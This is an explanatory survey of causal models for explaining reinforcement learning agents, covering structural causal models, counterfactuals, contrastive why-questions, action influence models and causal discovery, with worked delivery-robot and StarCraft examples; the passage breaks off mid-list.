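# Causal explanation of reinforcement learning agents and the limits of causal models

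## Reinforcement learning agents, causal models and why-questions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act. In each round, the agent starts in some situation, takes an action, receives a number called the reward and arrives in a new situation. Over many rounds, it learns to take the actions that bring more reward in the long run. Engineers use the method for robots, driving and games, usually with a neural network that turns the agent's situation into an action. Nobody can simply read the reason for a particular action off the network's weights.

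A causal model is one tool for supplying such reasons. It represents which quantities depend on which others, and by what rule, so that a person can work out why an agent acted as it did and what would have changed its choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces the idea to the work of the biologist and statistician Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Applying a causal model to a learning agent takes some care, because the agent both responds to its surroundings and changes them.

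### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical description of an agent's task is the Markov decision process. A state fully describes the agent's situation at one moment, using state variables such as battery level or position. In each state the agent chooses an action. Transition probabilities specify how likely each next state is, given the current state and action. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities do not depend on anything earlier than the current state. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

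The process is written as (S, A, P, R, γ), where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, P(s′ | s, a) the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, R(s, a) the reward and γ the discount factor. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, add the probability of each starting state.

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. It may be deterministic, π(s) = a, or it may give each action a probability, π(a | s). The return from time t onwards is the discounted sum of rewards,

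G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

and a value function is the return one can expect. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines two of them. V^π(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows policy π throughout. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a, whatever π would have picked, and follows π after that.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for a delivery, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and a robot that sets out on a low battery runs out of power half the time and earns nothing. When the battery is low, setting out at once has an expected return of 0.5 × 10 = 5. Recharging for one step and delivering on the next has an expected return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so a policy that maximises expected return will recharge first.

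### Structural causal models

A structural causal model has four parts, which Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write as (U, V, F, P(U)). V contains the observed variables. U contains the noise variables, which stand for everything outside the model that still affects it. F has one equation for each observed variable,

v_i = f_i(pa_i, u_i)

where pa_i are the values of the variable's direct causes (its "parents") and u_i is its noise. P(U) gives the probability of each setting of the noise. Once the noise has taken its values the equations fix everything else, so all the chance in the model sits in the noise.

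The causal graph of such a model has an arrow from each direct cause to the variable it affects. It contains less information than the equations, since an arrow shows that one variable depends on another but not how. A double-headed arrow between two variables represents a hidden common cause, an unrecorded variable that affects both and makes them vary together.

An intervention sets a variable from outside. It replaces the variable's own equation with a constant, written do(X = x), and leaves every other equation unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gas grill, whose flame normally depends on the gas and the igniter. If a cook instead pours in kerosene and lights it with a match, the meat still cooks according to the flame, but the gas knob stays where it was and the flame no longer indicates its position. An intervention can also replace the equation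 with a rule instead of a constant. Bareinboim and colleagues treat the adoption of a new policy as an intervention that replaces the equation for the action with that policy.

A counterfactual is about one particular case that has already happened. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, computes it in three steps:

1. Infer the noise. Use the evidence e from the actual case to update the noise probabilities from P(u) to P(u | e). Pearl's name for this is abduction.
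2. Change the variable. Replace the equation for X by X = x.
3. Recompute. Solve the altered equations with the updated noise and read off the result.

The imagined case keeps the noise inferred from the real one. Without that step, the calculation would give the effect of an intervention on cases in general.

### A delivery robot

Take a delivery robot with a fixed rule. If its battery is low, it recharges. Otherwise it detours if the corridor is blocked and goes straight if the corridor is clear. Half of its trips fall in the evening, when the battery is low with probability 0.8 and the corridor is blocked with probability 0.8, independently of each other. By day each probability is 0.2. As a structural causal model, with three independent noise variables spread evenly between 0 and 1:

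- Time = evening if U₁ < 0.5, otherwise day
- Battery = low if U₂ < 0.8 in the evening, or if U₂ < 0.2 by day; otherwise charged
- Corridor = blocked if U₃ < 0.8 in the evening, or if U₃ < 0.2 by day; otherwise clear
- Action = recharge if the battery is low; detour if it is charged and the corridor blocked; straight if it is charged and the corridor clear

Now suppose an analyst has only a log of corridor states and actions. The corridor is blocked on half of all trips. The corridor is blocked and the battery is low on 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.34 of trips, so the robot recharges on 0.34 / 0.5 = 68% of trips with a blocked corridor. The corridor is clear and the battery is low on 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 of trips, so the robot recharges on 0.16 / 0.5 = 32% of trips with a clear corridor. From these figures, obstacles strongly appear to cause the robot to recharge.

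Blocking the corridor does not make the robot more likely to recharge. In the log, P(recharge | blocked) = 0.68 and P(recharge | clear) = 0.32, but this gap arises entirely because evening makes both low batteries and blocked corridors more likely. If somebody blocks or clears the corridor by hand, regardless of the hour, its state no longer depends on the time of day. The battery is still low half the time, and the robot recharges in 50% of cases either way, so P(recharge | do(blocked)) = P(recharge | do(clear)) = 0.5.

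An analyst who has the time of day in the log can get to 50% without touching the corridor. The adjustment formula in Pearl is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_s P(y | x, s) P(s)

which here means taking the recharging rate for blocked corridors within each time of day and weighting it by how common that time is: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Recording the battery instead would do equally well. The requirement is roughly that the recorded variables block every path between cause and effect that ends with an arrow into the cause, and the only such path here runs from the corridor back to the time of day, on to the battery and so to the action.

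A hidden common cause can also make the worse of two treatments look better. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic whose physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to the rest, while age also affects recovery. With one choice of the model's free parameter, the recorded recovery rate is zero for treatment 0 and 25% for treatment 1. Yet 40% of patients would recover if everyone received treatment 0, and only 20% if everyone received treatment 1.

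Their other example concerns the Markov decision process itself. A store manager decides each day whether to restock, and unrecorded operating errors affect both the decision and the profit. On days when the manager leaves an empty store empty, the average profit is 0.1. An automated system that made the same choice without those errors would earn 0.82. A table of transition probabilities and rewards that describes what an onlooker sees can therefore differ from one that describes what a new decision maker would get. The structural model yields both. An agent's own log is safer in this respect if it contains everything the policy reads, because hidden variables can then affect the action only through what is recorded. This protects conclusions about the actions' effects, but it does not help the analyst above, who wanted to know which feature of the state drove the action and could see only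 one.

Questions about the robot's battery bring in the counterfactual as well. How likely is a detour when the battery is charged?

| What the person does | Chance of a detour |
|---|---|
| Picks out logged trips on which the battery happened to be charged | 32% |
| Keeps the battery charged on every trip, by intervention | 50% |
| Takes a trip on which the robot recharged and asks what it would have done on a charged battery | 68% |

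The answer in the last row follows from the three steps. The robot recharged, so its battery was low, which means the trip fell in the evening with probability 0.8 and the corridor was blocked with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If we then set the battery to charged, the robot detours exactly when the corridor is blocked, so it would have detoured with probability 0.68. If the log also shows that the corridor was blocked on that trip, the detour is certain. Setting the battery to charged removes its dependence on the time of day, so we can't infer from it that the trip was in the daytime and the corridor probably clear. We can calculate an exact answer only because we know the equations. Nobody can run the same trip twice, and data alone may not determine the probability.

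### Why-questions and their foils

Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie call these three kinds of reasoning seeing, doing and imagining, and arrange them as a ladder. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophy and psychology can offer the field, Miller (2017) puts why-questions on the top rung, imagining, because answering one means undoing an event and simulating another. In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) instead put a robot's "Why am I going to do it?" on the doing rung and reserve imagining for "Why did I do this instead of that?"

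The split matters less if every why-question implicitly asks for a contrast, as most authors think, according to Miller. On this view, people who ask "Why P?" mean "Why P rather than Q?" The philosopher Peter Lipton called P the fact and Q the foil. The reasoning is that people mostly ask about what surprised them, and they are surprised because they expected something else. In an example from *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026), a barn burns down. "Because there was oxygen in the barn" is true but useless as an explanation, since the neighbouring buildings had oxygen too and did not burn. Lipton requires a good answer to cite a cause that is present in the history of the fact and absent from that of the foil, such as a lit cigarette in the hay.

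With the robot one can compute how the foil changes the answer. Say the battery was low, the corridor was blocked and the robot recharged. Why did it recharge rather than detour? Because the battery was low: charge the battery, change nothing else, and it detours. Why did it recharge rather than go straight? Charging the battery is now not enough, because the corridor would still have forced a detour. The answer has to mention the battery and the corridor together, although the corridor made no difference to whether the robot recharged. (Joseph Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause makes precise which facts an event depended on in a particular case.)

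Some why-questions compare two events that both happened, such as "Why did it recharge on Tuesday, when on Monday it went straight?" Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) calls the second event a surrogate and uses structural models to show that these questions differ from questions about a foil, an imagined alternative that is incompatible with the fact. The fact and its surrogate occurred in different situations, and the answer lies in how those situations differed.

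The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, whom Miller cites, hold that why-questions do not always have a foil. Some people, they argue, ask about a plain fact out of curiosity and want the unbroken chain of causes that led to it. This seems right for an engineer writing up an accident. Still, contrastive questions have a practical advantage because one can answer them completely without knowing all the causes of the fact. Reading a bare "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not P?" loses this advantage because, as Lipton showed, it amounts to asking for every cause of P.

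Somebody therefore has to work out the foil, and can get it wrong. Asked why he robbed banks, Willie Sutton replied that the money was there, which explains why he robbed banks rather than other places. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) gave 200 people fifteen short stories. One group picked the alternative that a questioner had in mind, and other groups judged what might happen next, what was closest to the event, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead tracked the choice of foil best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for prior expectation. Of four language models from 2025 or earlier given the same task, Llama-3.1-70B agreed with the most common human choice on 12 of the 15 stories, GPT-5.2 on 10, and two smaller models on 6 and 5. A system that explains an agent would do well to ask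 which alternative the user means.

### What a causal model of an agent may describe

A why-question can be about different things even when it states the foil. For example, someone might ask why a robot recharges when its battery is low rather than setting out. One answer is that robots with low batteries run flat on the way. Another is that the robot's rule checks the battery before anything else. A third is that some training runs ended in a dead battery and no reward. All three may be right, but each uses a different causal model: the first of the environment that the actions affect, the second of the rule that picks the action, and the third of the computation or training that produced the rule.

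Models of the environment are common in this field. Madumal (2019), in *Explainable Agency in Intelligent Agents*, proposed a graph with state variables and rewards as its nodes and actions as its edges. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fits a function s′ = f(s, a) that predicts the next state, and uses its derivative with respect to the current state to explain why the agent acts as it does. But that derivative does not include the policy. If the robot were given a new rule, to recharge every evening whatever its battery level, its batteries would still run flat under load exactly as before. An explanation computed from the environment alone would therefore stay the same, even though the robot would now be recharging for a different reason.

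*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a vehicle that took road A, assumes that any other route would have taken longer, and infers that the vehicle took road A to save time. This follows if the vehicle chooses routes by travel time, but a vehicle that had merely learned to copy earlier drivers would also take road A. Miller distinguishes an explanation of a decision from a justification, which shows why the decision was good but need not describe how it was made. A model of the agent's surroundings gives a justification, but explaining the decision requires a further premise about the agent.

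The rule that picks the action is the last of the four equations in the robot's structural model. Bareinboim and colleagues divide the equations the same way in their clinic example, where the physician controls the equation for treatment and nature controls the equation for recovery. One can study a rule by intervening on its inputs, for example by changing the battery reading while holding the clock and the corridor fixed, and checking whether the action changes. This test would immediately identify the robot that recharges by the clock, because its action would not change. If the policy is software, the test can be run by altering its inputs, without a corridor.

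It leaves open why the robot has that rule and not another. For that one needs the training, and here too there are equations. In Q-learning, a standard method that Saulières sets out, the agent keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

where α is the learning rate and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. Say that on a low battery the estimate is 9.5 for setting out and 9 for recharging, so that a robot which takes the higher estimate sets out. It runs flat and earns nothing. With α = 0.1 the estimate for setting out drops to 9.5 + 0.1 × (0 − 9.5) = 8.55, and from then on the robot recharges. Had that run ended in a delivery worth 10 points, the estimate would have risen to 9.55 and the rule would have stayed as it was. The failed run is a cause of the present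 rule, and no test of the finished policy could reveal it.

Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys of explainable reinforcement learning and counted 192 papers that explain a policy as a whole, 105 that explain single actions and only 17 that explain how learning produced the policy. They also describe a music recommender that answers one request in ten with *The Final Countdown*. Explanations of single actions would miss this fault because it lies in how often the song is played.

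## Explaining an action by the effects it leads to

People often explain an action by what it will bring about, as when they say the delivery robot recharges so that it can make its next delivery. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) built a program that explains a trained agent's actions this way. The program follows a causal graph of the agent's surroundings from the action, through the variables it changes, to the reward. Their main example is a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with nine state variables and four actions. The agents in this line of work are small, and the test results below all date from before 2025.

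### Action influence models

An action influence model is a structural causal model in which each arrow is labeled with an action. Formally, it is a pair (S_a, F). S_a = (U, V, R, A) consists of the noise variables U, the observed variables V, the range of values R that each variable can take, and the agent's actions A. F contains the equations. A variable X has a separate equation, written F_{X.A}, for each action that affects it, because actions such as building a depot and launching an attack change the world in different ways. Any variable with no outgoing arrow is a reward variable.

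A person draws the graph by hand. The StarCraft graph has these arrows:

| Action on the arrow | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Build supply depot | workers | supply depots |
| Build barracks | workers | barracks |
| Train offensive unit | supply depots, barracks | army size |
| Attack | army size, army health, army location, enemy location | units destroyed, buildings destroyed |

This makes five equations. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) counts one for every pair of action and variable, which would be 4 × 9 = 36 here, and treats them as a set of ordinary structural models, one per action. The hand-drawn graph needs only five because most actions have no effect on most variables.

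The graph shows which variables affect which, and the equations for those effects are fitted to data from the agent's own training. At each step the program saves the state, the action, the reward and the next state, a technique called experience replay. It then draws small random batches of these records and fits the equations by regression. A step on which the agent built a supply depot updates only F_{S.As}(W), which predicts the number of depots S from the number of workers W under the action A_s, "build supply depot". A step on which it trained a soldier updates only the equation that predicts army size from depots and barracks. Any regression method can be used, and Madumal and colleagues tried linear equations, decision trees and small neural networks. They wanted equations accurate enough to explain single cases, which takes less accuracy than simulating the game.

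### From the action to the reward

To explain why the agent built a supply depot, the program starts at the variable that the action changes, the number of depots. It follows the arrows by depth-first search, going down one path to its end before trying the next, and stops when it has found every reward variable it can reach. The arrows lead from depots to army size, and from there to units destroyed and buildings destroyed. A complete explanation lists all these variables with their current values.

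On a large graph such a list would overwhelm the reader, so Madumal and colleagues define a shorter one, the minimally complete explanation. It includes the variable that the action changes directly, as the immediate reason, and the reward variables along with the variables just before them, since a reward by itself is only a number. It omits the variables in between. They based this choice on work by the psychologists John McClure and Denis Hilton, who found that people regard the goal as the most important part of explaining an action.

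The StarCraft chain is so short that the explanation includes every step. Suppose the delivery robot's graph had a longer chain, from recharging to battery level, then range, arrival at the store, parcel on board and parcels delivered. The short explanation would be that the robot recharged to raise its battery level, so as to have a parcel on board and deliver it. This omits range and arrival at the store, the two steps that would explain how a battery helps to load a parcel. Madumal and colleagues accept that the right steps to omit depend on what the listener already knows, but their program omits the same part of the chain for every listener.

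*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes action influence models as a way to explain policies, but the "why" answer uses neither the policy nor the fitted equations. It uses only the graph and the values of the variables in the current state. An untrained agent that picked its actions at random would therefore get the same explanation for building a supply depot, including the goal of destroying units and buildings.

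The chain also depends on actions the agent has not yet taken. A depot adds to the army only if the agent then trains soldiers, and the army destroys something only if the agent attacks. The explanation assumes the agent will do both, but the model includes no check on whether this agent is likely to do either.

### Why not build barracks?

For a "why not" question the program compares two chains, one for the action taken and one for the foil. In the published example the agent has built a supply depot and someone asks why it did not build barracks. The program replies that building a depot is more desirable, in order to have more supply depots, and that the goal is to have more destroyed units and buildings. Behind this reply stand two sets of values:

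| Variable | Actual state | Counterfactual instantiation |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 12 | 12 |
| Supply depots | 1 | 3 |
| Barracks | 2 | 2 |
| Army size | 22 | 22 |
| Units destroyed | 10 | 10 |
| Buildings destroyed | 7 | 7 |

The program keeps only what differs between the columns, so the explanation comes down to one supply depot against three.

The published values in the right-hand column do not follow the formal definition. Under that definition, the variables that come before the imagined action in the graph keep their current values, and the structural equations compute those that come after it. Imagining "build barracks" should therefore raise the number of barracks, and perhaps then the army size and the rewards. Instead, the barracks stay at 2 and the depots go from 1 to 3, which cannot be a consequence of building barracks because that action does not affect depots.

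Madumal and colleagues also describe the column informally, as the "optimal" conditions under which the agent would choose the other action. This description fits the numbers better, because the agent has one depot and would switch to building barracks once it had three. But on this reading the model has to predict when the agent would switch, and none of its equations outputs an action.

The 3 may come from the regression. As the graph is drawn, the depot equation's only input is the number of workers, so it cannot add one to the current number of depots. At best, it can return the number of depots the agent typically had after building one with 12 workers. If that number was 3, then the 3 reflects the agent's habits during training, even though the equation should describe only the game.

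Whatever its source, the column does not come from simulating a game in which the agent builds barracks. The program never runs the policy forward from that point, so it cannot tell whether the agent would have ended up with a larger army or lost the match. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 survey, compares the method with one by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues, which simulates both courses of action for a fixed number of steps and then compares the states they pass through.

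The column is also not a counterfactual in Pearl's three-step sense. Madumal and colleagues set every variable from the observed state, which, as they note, makes the noise variables irrelevant. This leaves no noise to infer from the actual case and carry over into the imagined one. In a game where luck matters, equations used this way can at most predict what tends to happen in states like the present one.

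### Predicting the next action

Madumal and colleagues tested their equations by using them to predict what the agent would do next. The program feeds the current state s into every equation, compares each prediction with the variable's present value, and picks the action whose equation gives the largest gap:

predicted action = the A for which |F_{X.A}(s) − X| is largest

In the state from the barracks example, suppose the depot equation returns 3, the barracks equation 2 and the army equation 23, while both attack equations return roughly the present values. The gaps are 2 for building a depot, 0 for building barracks and 1 for training a soldier, so the program predicts that the agent will build a supply depot.

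Predictions made with linear equations were correct 94.7% of the time in the simplified StarCraft task, 83.8% in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, between 68% and 70% in three other standard tasks, and 56.9% in BipedalWalker, a two-legged walking task. Madumal and colleagues attribute the BipedalWalker result to the task's continuous actions, which the model cannot handle accurately. Neural networks improved accuracy by less than four percentage points in every task, and in StarCraft they took 3.33 seconds to fit, compared with 0.144 seconds for linear equations. Madumal and colleagues do not report how accurate it would be to always guess the most common action, so it is hard to judge how much the equations contributed to the 94.7% accuracy in StarCraft.

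It is also unclear what a high score would show, because the equations predict how the surroundings change, while the test is about predicting what the agent will do. Madumal and colleagues connect the two by assuming that the agent tries to follow the optimal policy and will therefore take the action with the biggest impact. Their measure of impact is crude. It takes the absolute difference, so a large loss counts as much as a large gain, and it gives one supply depot the same weight as one destroyed building.

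More accurate equations could make the predictions worse. The correct equation for depots is presumably that building one adds one. This gives a gap of 1 whether the agent has one depot or ten, so the gap doesn't help predict when the agent will build. An equation that uses only the number of workers, and returns the agent's usual 3 depots, gives a gap of 2 when there is one depot and 0 when there are three. It would predict the agent's behaviour much better, even though it would be much worse at predicting the game. If the StarCraft score arose this way, it is evidence that the equations partly reflect the agent's habits, and only weak evidence that they describe how the game works.

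An observer can predict an agent's actions well and be wrong about the reasons for them. For example, one variant of the delivery robot recharges every evening regardless of its battery level. An observer who wrongly believes that it recharges whenever the battery is low will still predict correctly on evening trips with a low battery and on daytime trips with a charged one. These make up 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 80% of all trips, so the observer's predictions are more accurate than those of the linear equations in four of the six tasks.

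### Distal explanations

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up to the model, raises much the same objection, that the structural equations describe the environment and so can justify an action without explaining why the agent chose it. The follow-up keeps the hand-drawn graph and adds two learned parts. A decision tree represents the policy, and a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step, predicts a later action.

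The later action matters because it is part of what psychologists call an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, rain from a storm enables someone to slip on ice the next day, and the slip causes an accident. In StarCraft, the agent must build barracks before it can train marines, so building barracks enables training, which enlarges the army. When people wrote their own explanations of the StarCraft agent, they often mentioned such a future action. Psychologists use "distal" for a remote cause in the past, but here the distal action is in the agent's future.

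#### The tree that stands for the policy

A decision tree maps a state to an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. The program fits one to the agent's logged state-action pairs, so the tree is a surrogate model of the policy. To keep the explanations short, the tree can have no more leaves (end points) than the agent has actions. The StarCraft agent has four actions, so its tree can contain at most three tests.

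The tree gives a different kind of answer to the barracks question. In the new example, the agent has three barracks and builds a supply depot. The tree's path to that action requires an army of at most 5 and more than 2 barracks. When the program moves the number of barracks just past the threshold, to 1.99, the tree returns "build barracks" instead. The explanation contrasts 3 barracks with 1.99, which in whole numbers means two or fewer. So the agent already had enough barracks, and that is why it did not build more. This answer describes a rule for choosing actions, which the earlier answer about depots could not do.

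However, the rule comes from the tree. Finding out whether the agent itself would have built barracks in the altered state would require running its network on that state, and the published results do not include this check.

To answer a "why" question, the program uses the causal graph to filter the tree's conditions. If the question is why the agent built a depot, the program finds that the tree tested army size and the number of barracks. In the graph, the chain from depots to reward passes through army size but not barracks. The program therefore drops the number of barracks as causally irrelevant and explains the depot by the army size (4 in the published example) and the goal of destroying units and buildings.

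This filter seems to be a mistake. The graph shows what an action affects, while the tree shows what the choice of action depended on, and a variable can matter to the choice without being affected by the action. In the tree above, the choice between building a depot and building barracks depends on the number of barracks, yet the filter removes that variable because building a depot does not change it. Similarly, the delivery robot detours because the corridor is blocked, but the filter would remove the blocked corridor from the explanation because detouring does not unblock it.

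#### The network that predicts a later action

The recurrent network has one hidden layer of ten units. It takes a sequence of past states and actions and outputs the distal action and the agent's expected reward. Each training sequence ends in an action that completes a causal chain, which in StarCraft is always "attack". The correct output is the next action in the log that lies on the chain. The program includes the predicted action in its explanation only if that action also appears on the graph's chain for the current action.

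When the agent trains a marine and someone asks why it did not build barracks, the two models give different explanations. The older model's explanation is that training a marine adds army units, with the usual goal of destroying units and buildings. The distal model's explanation is that the army is below "the optimal number 18" and that training a marine enables an attack, with the same goal. (The tree's values in this example are 10 units against 5, so the 18 must have some other source.) The second explanation is better in one respect. Marines destroy buildings by attacking, and the distal model uses the agent's past behaviour as some evidence that an attack is coming.

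The network learns only which actions tend to follow which. If the delivery robot always switched on its lights before a delivery, the network could learn to predict the delivery from the lights, even though the robot could deliver in the dark. Only the hand-drawn graph rules out the claim that the lights enable the delivery, so the word "enables" in these explanations reflects the judgement of whoever drew the graph.

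#### How well the tree predicts

The follow-up repeated the prediction test on the same six tasks. The percentages below are for linear structural equations, for the tree with no more leaves than there are actions, and for a tree of unlimited size.

| Task | State variables / actions | Linear equations | Limited tree | Unlimited tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 / 2 | 83.8 | 96.8 | 97.1 |
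| MountainCar | 3 / 3 | 69.7 | 88.7 | 86.8 |
| Taxi | 4 / 6 | 68.2 | 82.4 | 86.2 |
| LunarLander | 8 / 4 | 68.4 | 72.8 | 72.9 |
| BipedalWalker | 14 / 4 | 56.9 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
| StarCraft | 9 / 4 | 94.7 | 97.4 | 86.0 |

The limited tree predicts the agent's actions more accurately than the equations do in every environment, as expected, because the program fits the tree to those actions and the equations to the next state. In LunarLander, its lead over the best equations, those fitted with a neural network, is less than one percentage point. The limited tree is almost as accurate as the unlimited one, and in StarCraft it is much more accurate. There, a handful of yes-or-no questions reproduces 97% of the agent's choices, which also shows how simple this agent is. The tree mispredicts more than a quarter of the actions in LunarLander and almost a third in BipedalWalker, and in those cases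 it would give reasons for something the agent did not do.

All these figures are for trees. The paper reports no accuracy for the recurrent network, so the prediction of the future action, which is the distinctive part of a distal explanation, has not been tested computationally.

### Conditions on the graph, the actions and the rewards

Both models start from a graph that a person has drawn and that contains no loops. Madumal and colleagues call the need for a given graph a weakness, though they also argue that the direction of cause and effect is much easier to write down than the equations, and that data can test it. The follow-up grants that drawing graphs by hand may become infeasible in larger domains. (Later methods learn the graph from the agent's experience.)

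The ban on loops limits the possible explanations even in a small game. The size of an army affects how many enemies it destroys, and the number of enemies left affects how much of the army survives. Arrows for both effects would form a loop unless the graph had a separate copy of each variable for every time step. In the StarCraft graph, an attack changes only the number of units and buildings destroyed. The program therefore can never explain a decision not to attack by saying that the agent would have lost its army, which is surely among the most common reasons for not attacking.

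*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022) lists discrete actions among the model's strong assumptions. A separate equation for each action makes sense when there are four actions, but not when an action can take any value in a range. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) describes a related difficulty in games with many independent units, where many units from both sides act at once and a change in the state can seldom be attributed to a single action. If attacking units can only attack, an arrow from them to the enemy's base is present whenever they are destroying it, and adds little to what a viewer can already see on the screen. The simplified StarCraft task avoids these problems by giving the agent four actions for its whole side.

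Linear equations are a further restriction, which Madumal and colleagues call a strong assumption and tie to the small number of variables. They fail where two conditions have to hold together. The follow-up paper has an example of a robot that fetches coffee: the user gets coffee only if the robot has some (C = 1) and is in the right place (L = 1). The paper writes the equation as C + L, which already equals 1 when only one of the conditions holds. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear fit is

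−0.25 + 0.5C + 0.5L

which gives 0.25 when one condition holds and 0.75 when both do, where the right answers are 0 and 1. The product C × L would be correct in every case. Training marines has the same structure, since without barracks no number of supply depots will produce a marine.

Finally, both models define the agent's goals as the reward variables at the end of the arrows. Every StarCraft answer above therefore gives destroying more units and buildings as the agent's goal, and would do so even for an agent that had only learned to protect its own army.

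## Learning the causal graph from the agent's experience

Madumal and colleagues could draw their StarCraft graph by hand because they knew the game. When nobody knows which variables affect which, a program can try to infer the arrows from a log of the agent's experience, a task called causal discovery. Yu, Ruan and Xing's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* uses a statistical test to decide whether to include each arrow. Zhang and colleagues' system, CausalXRL, instead estimates the size of each effect and keeps the arrows whose effect is clearly different from zero. In both methods, people still choose the variables, and the log contains only what the agent happened to try.

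### Testing for each arrow

Yu and colleagues divide every recorded step into inputs and outputs. The inputs u are the current state variables and the action. The outputs v are the next values of the state variables, plus outcomes such as whether a spacecraft crashed. Causes come before effects, so arrows can only run from inputs to outputs, and the program only has to decide which of them exist. It draws an arrow from u_i to v_j if

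u_i and v_j are dependent, given all the other inputs.

The program draws an arrow from u_i to v_j only if u_i still helps to predict v_j among steps that agree on every other input. It has to hold the other inputs fixed because inputs vary together, since the policy chooses the action based on the state and earlier events affect several state variables at once. Suppose that recharging fills the delivery robot's battery and a delivery drains it. The battery is full at the end of 68% of trips with a blocked corridor, but only 32% of trips with a clear one. Among trips with the same action, time of day and starting battery level, the corridor makes no difference to the final battery level, so the program draws no arrow from the corridor to the battery.

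A threshold η sets how much evidence of dependence is required to draw an arrow. A higher η requires less evidence and so allows more arrows. Yu and colleagues set η to 0.05 to explain a trained agent in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, and to 0.4 when they trained an agent on the same task. The number of arrows therefore depends partly on their choice of η.

They prove that the rule finds exactly the true arrows, whichever policy gathered the data, under two assumptions. The first is that the outputs of a step do not affect each other within that step. The second, called faithfulness, is that any independence between two variables in the data comes from the structure of the graph, not from a coincidence such as two effects cancelling out. They also take for granted that the recorded inputs include every common cause of the variables.

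### Joining the arrows into a chain

The resulting graph pools all the actions, although barracks matter for training a marine and not for building a depot. A separate graph for each action would need a separate share of the data, and would be impossible for an action that can take any value in a range. Yu and colleagues instead fit a small neural network for each output, which predicts the output from its direct causes and gives each of them an attention weight. The network computes a vector q_j from the action, and each state variable i has a learned vector k_i. The weight of variable i for output j is

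α_ij = exp(k_i · q_j) / (1 + Σ_m exp(k_m · q_j))

where m runs over the state variables with an arrow to j. The action itself gets the remaining weight. If two state variables have products of 2 and 0, for example, their weights are 0.79 and 0.11, and the action gets 0.11. With a cut-off of 0.2, only the first variable's arrow would count under this action.

To explain an action, the program simulates several steps ahead, using the learned equations to predict the environment and the agent's policy to choose the later actions. It copies the graph once for each step, keeps the arrows that apply to that step's action, and highlights every path from the current state to a reward. For a "why not" question, it substitutes the alternative action and simulates again. Unlike the hand-drawn models, this method runs the policy forward, so an agent that would never train marines gets a different causal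 chain from one that would.

In their StarCraft task, the agent earns a point for each new marine. One chain begins when it builds supply depots, increasing them from 7 to 11 and reducing its money from 505 to 330. The number of barracks then rises from 1 to 3 and then to 6, and at the fourth step the number of marines rises from 0 to 6, for a reward of 6. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent builds depots to get permission to build barracks and to supply its marines. The game does require a depot before any barracks, but one is enough and the agent already had seven. The chain can't reflect this because the attention weights depend only on the action, so the arrow from depots to barracks appears whether the agent has seven depots or none. Simulating the same steps without the new depots would show whether those depots made any difference.

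### Recovering a known graph

To check the arrows, Yu and colleagues built an artificial environment with five state variables, four actions and known equations. One of them is

x₃′ = x₃ + (x₁ if a = 0; x₂ if a = 1; 5 if a = 2; 10 if a = 3) + noise

Another variable acts as a clock. Both it and x₁ grow over time, so they correlate strongly although neither affects the other. The full method recovered 99.3% of the dependencies under each action correctly, compared with 97.0% for a separate graph per action and 90.0% for attention weights alone.

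There are 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 possible arrows, and the equations contain 26 of them. If every possible arrow counts equally, a graph with no arrows would score 74%. By the same measure, attention alone gets ten arrows wrong, and the full method gets fewer than one wrong on average. This is a good result, but the environment satisfies the tests' assumptions that there are no hidden variables and no effects within a time step.

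The StarCraft task shows why attention alone does worse. The agent builds more depots as the game goes on, so with every arrow allowed, the network gave the game clock a weight of about 0.78 in predicting the number of depots, as though the agent had four depots because the time was 140. The conditional independence tests removed the arrow from the clock to the depots.

### Estimating effects with regression trees

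CausalXRL uses Bayesian additive regression trees, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees and also gives a range of uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues developed it mainly for MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game in which each side controls many units at once. The variables are counts, such as the number of barracks on each team. The program builds the graph as follows:

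1. Replay games by the trained agent and keep only the records at which some variable changed.
2. Compute how much each variable changes by the next record, and rescale the levels so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.
3. For each pair of variables, fit trees that predict the change in variable i from the level of variable j and the levels of all the others except i.
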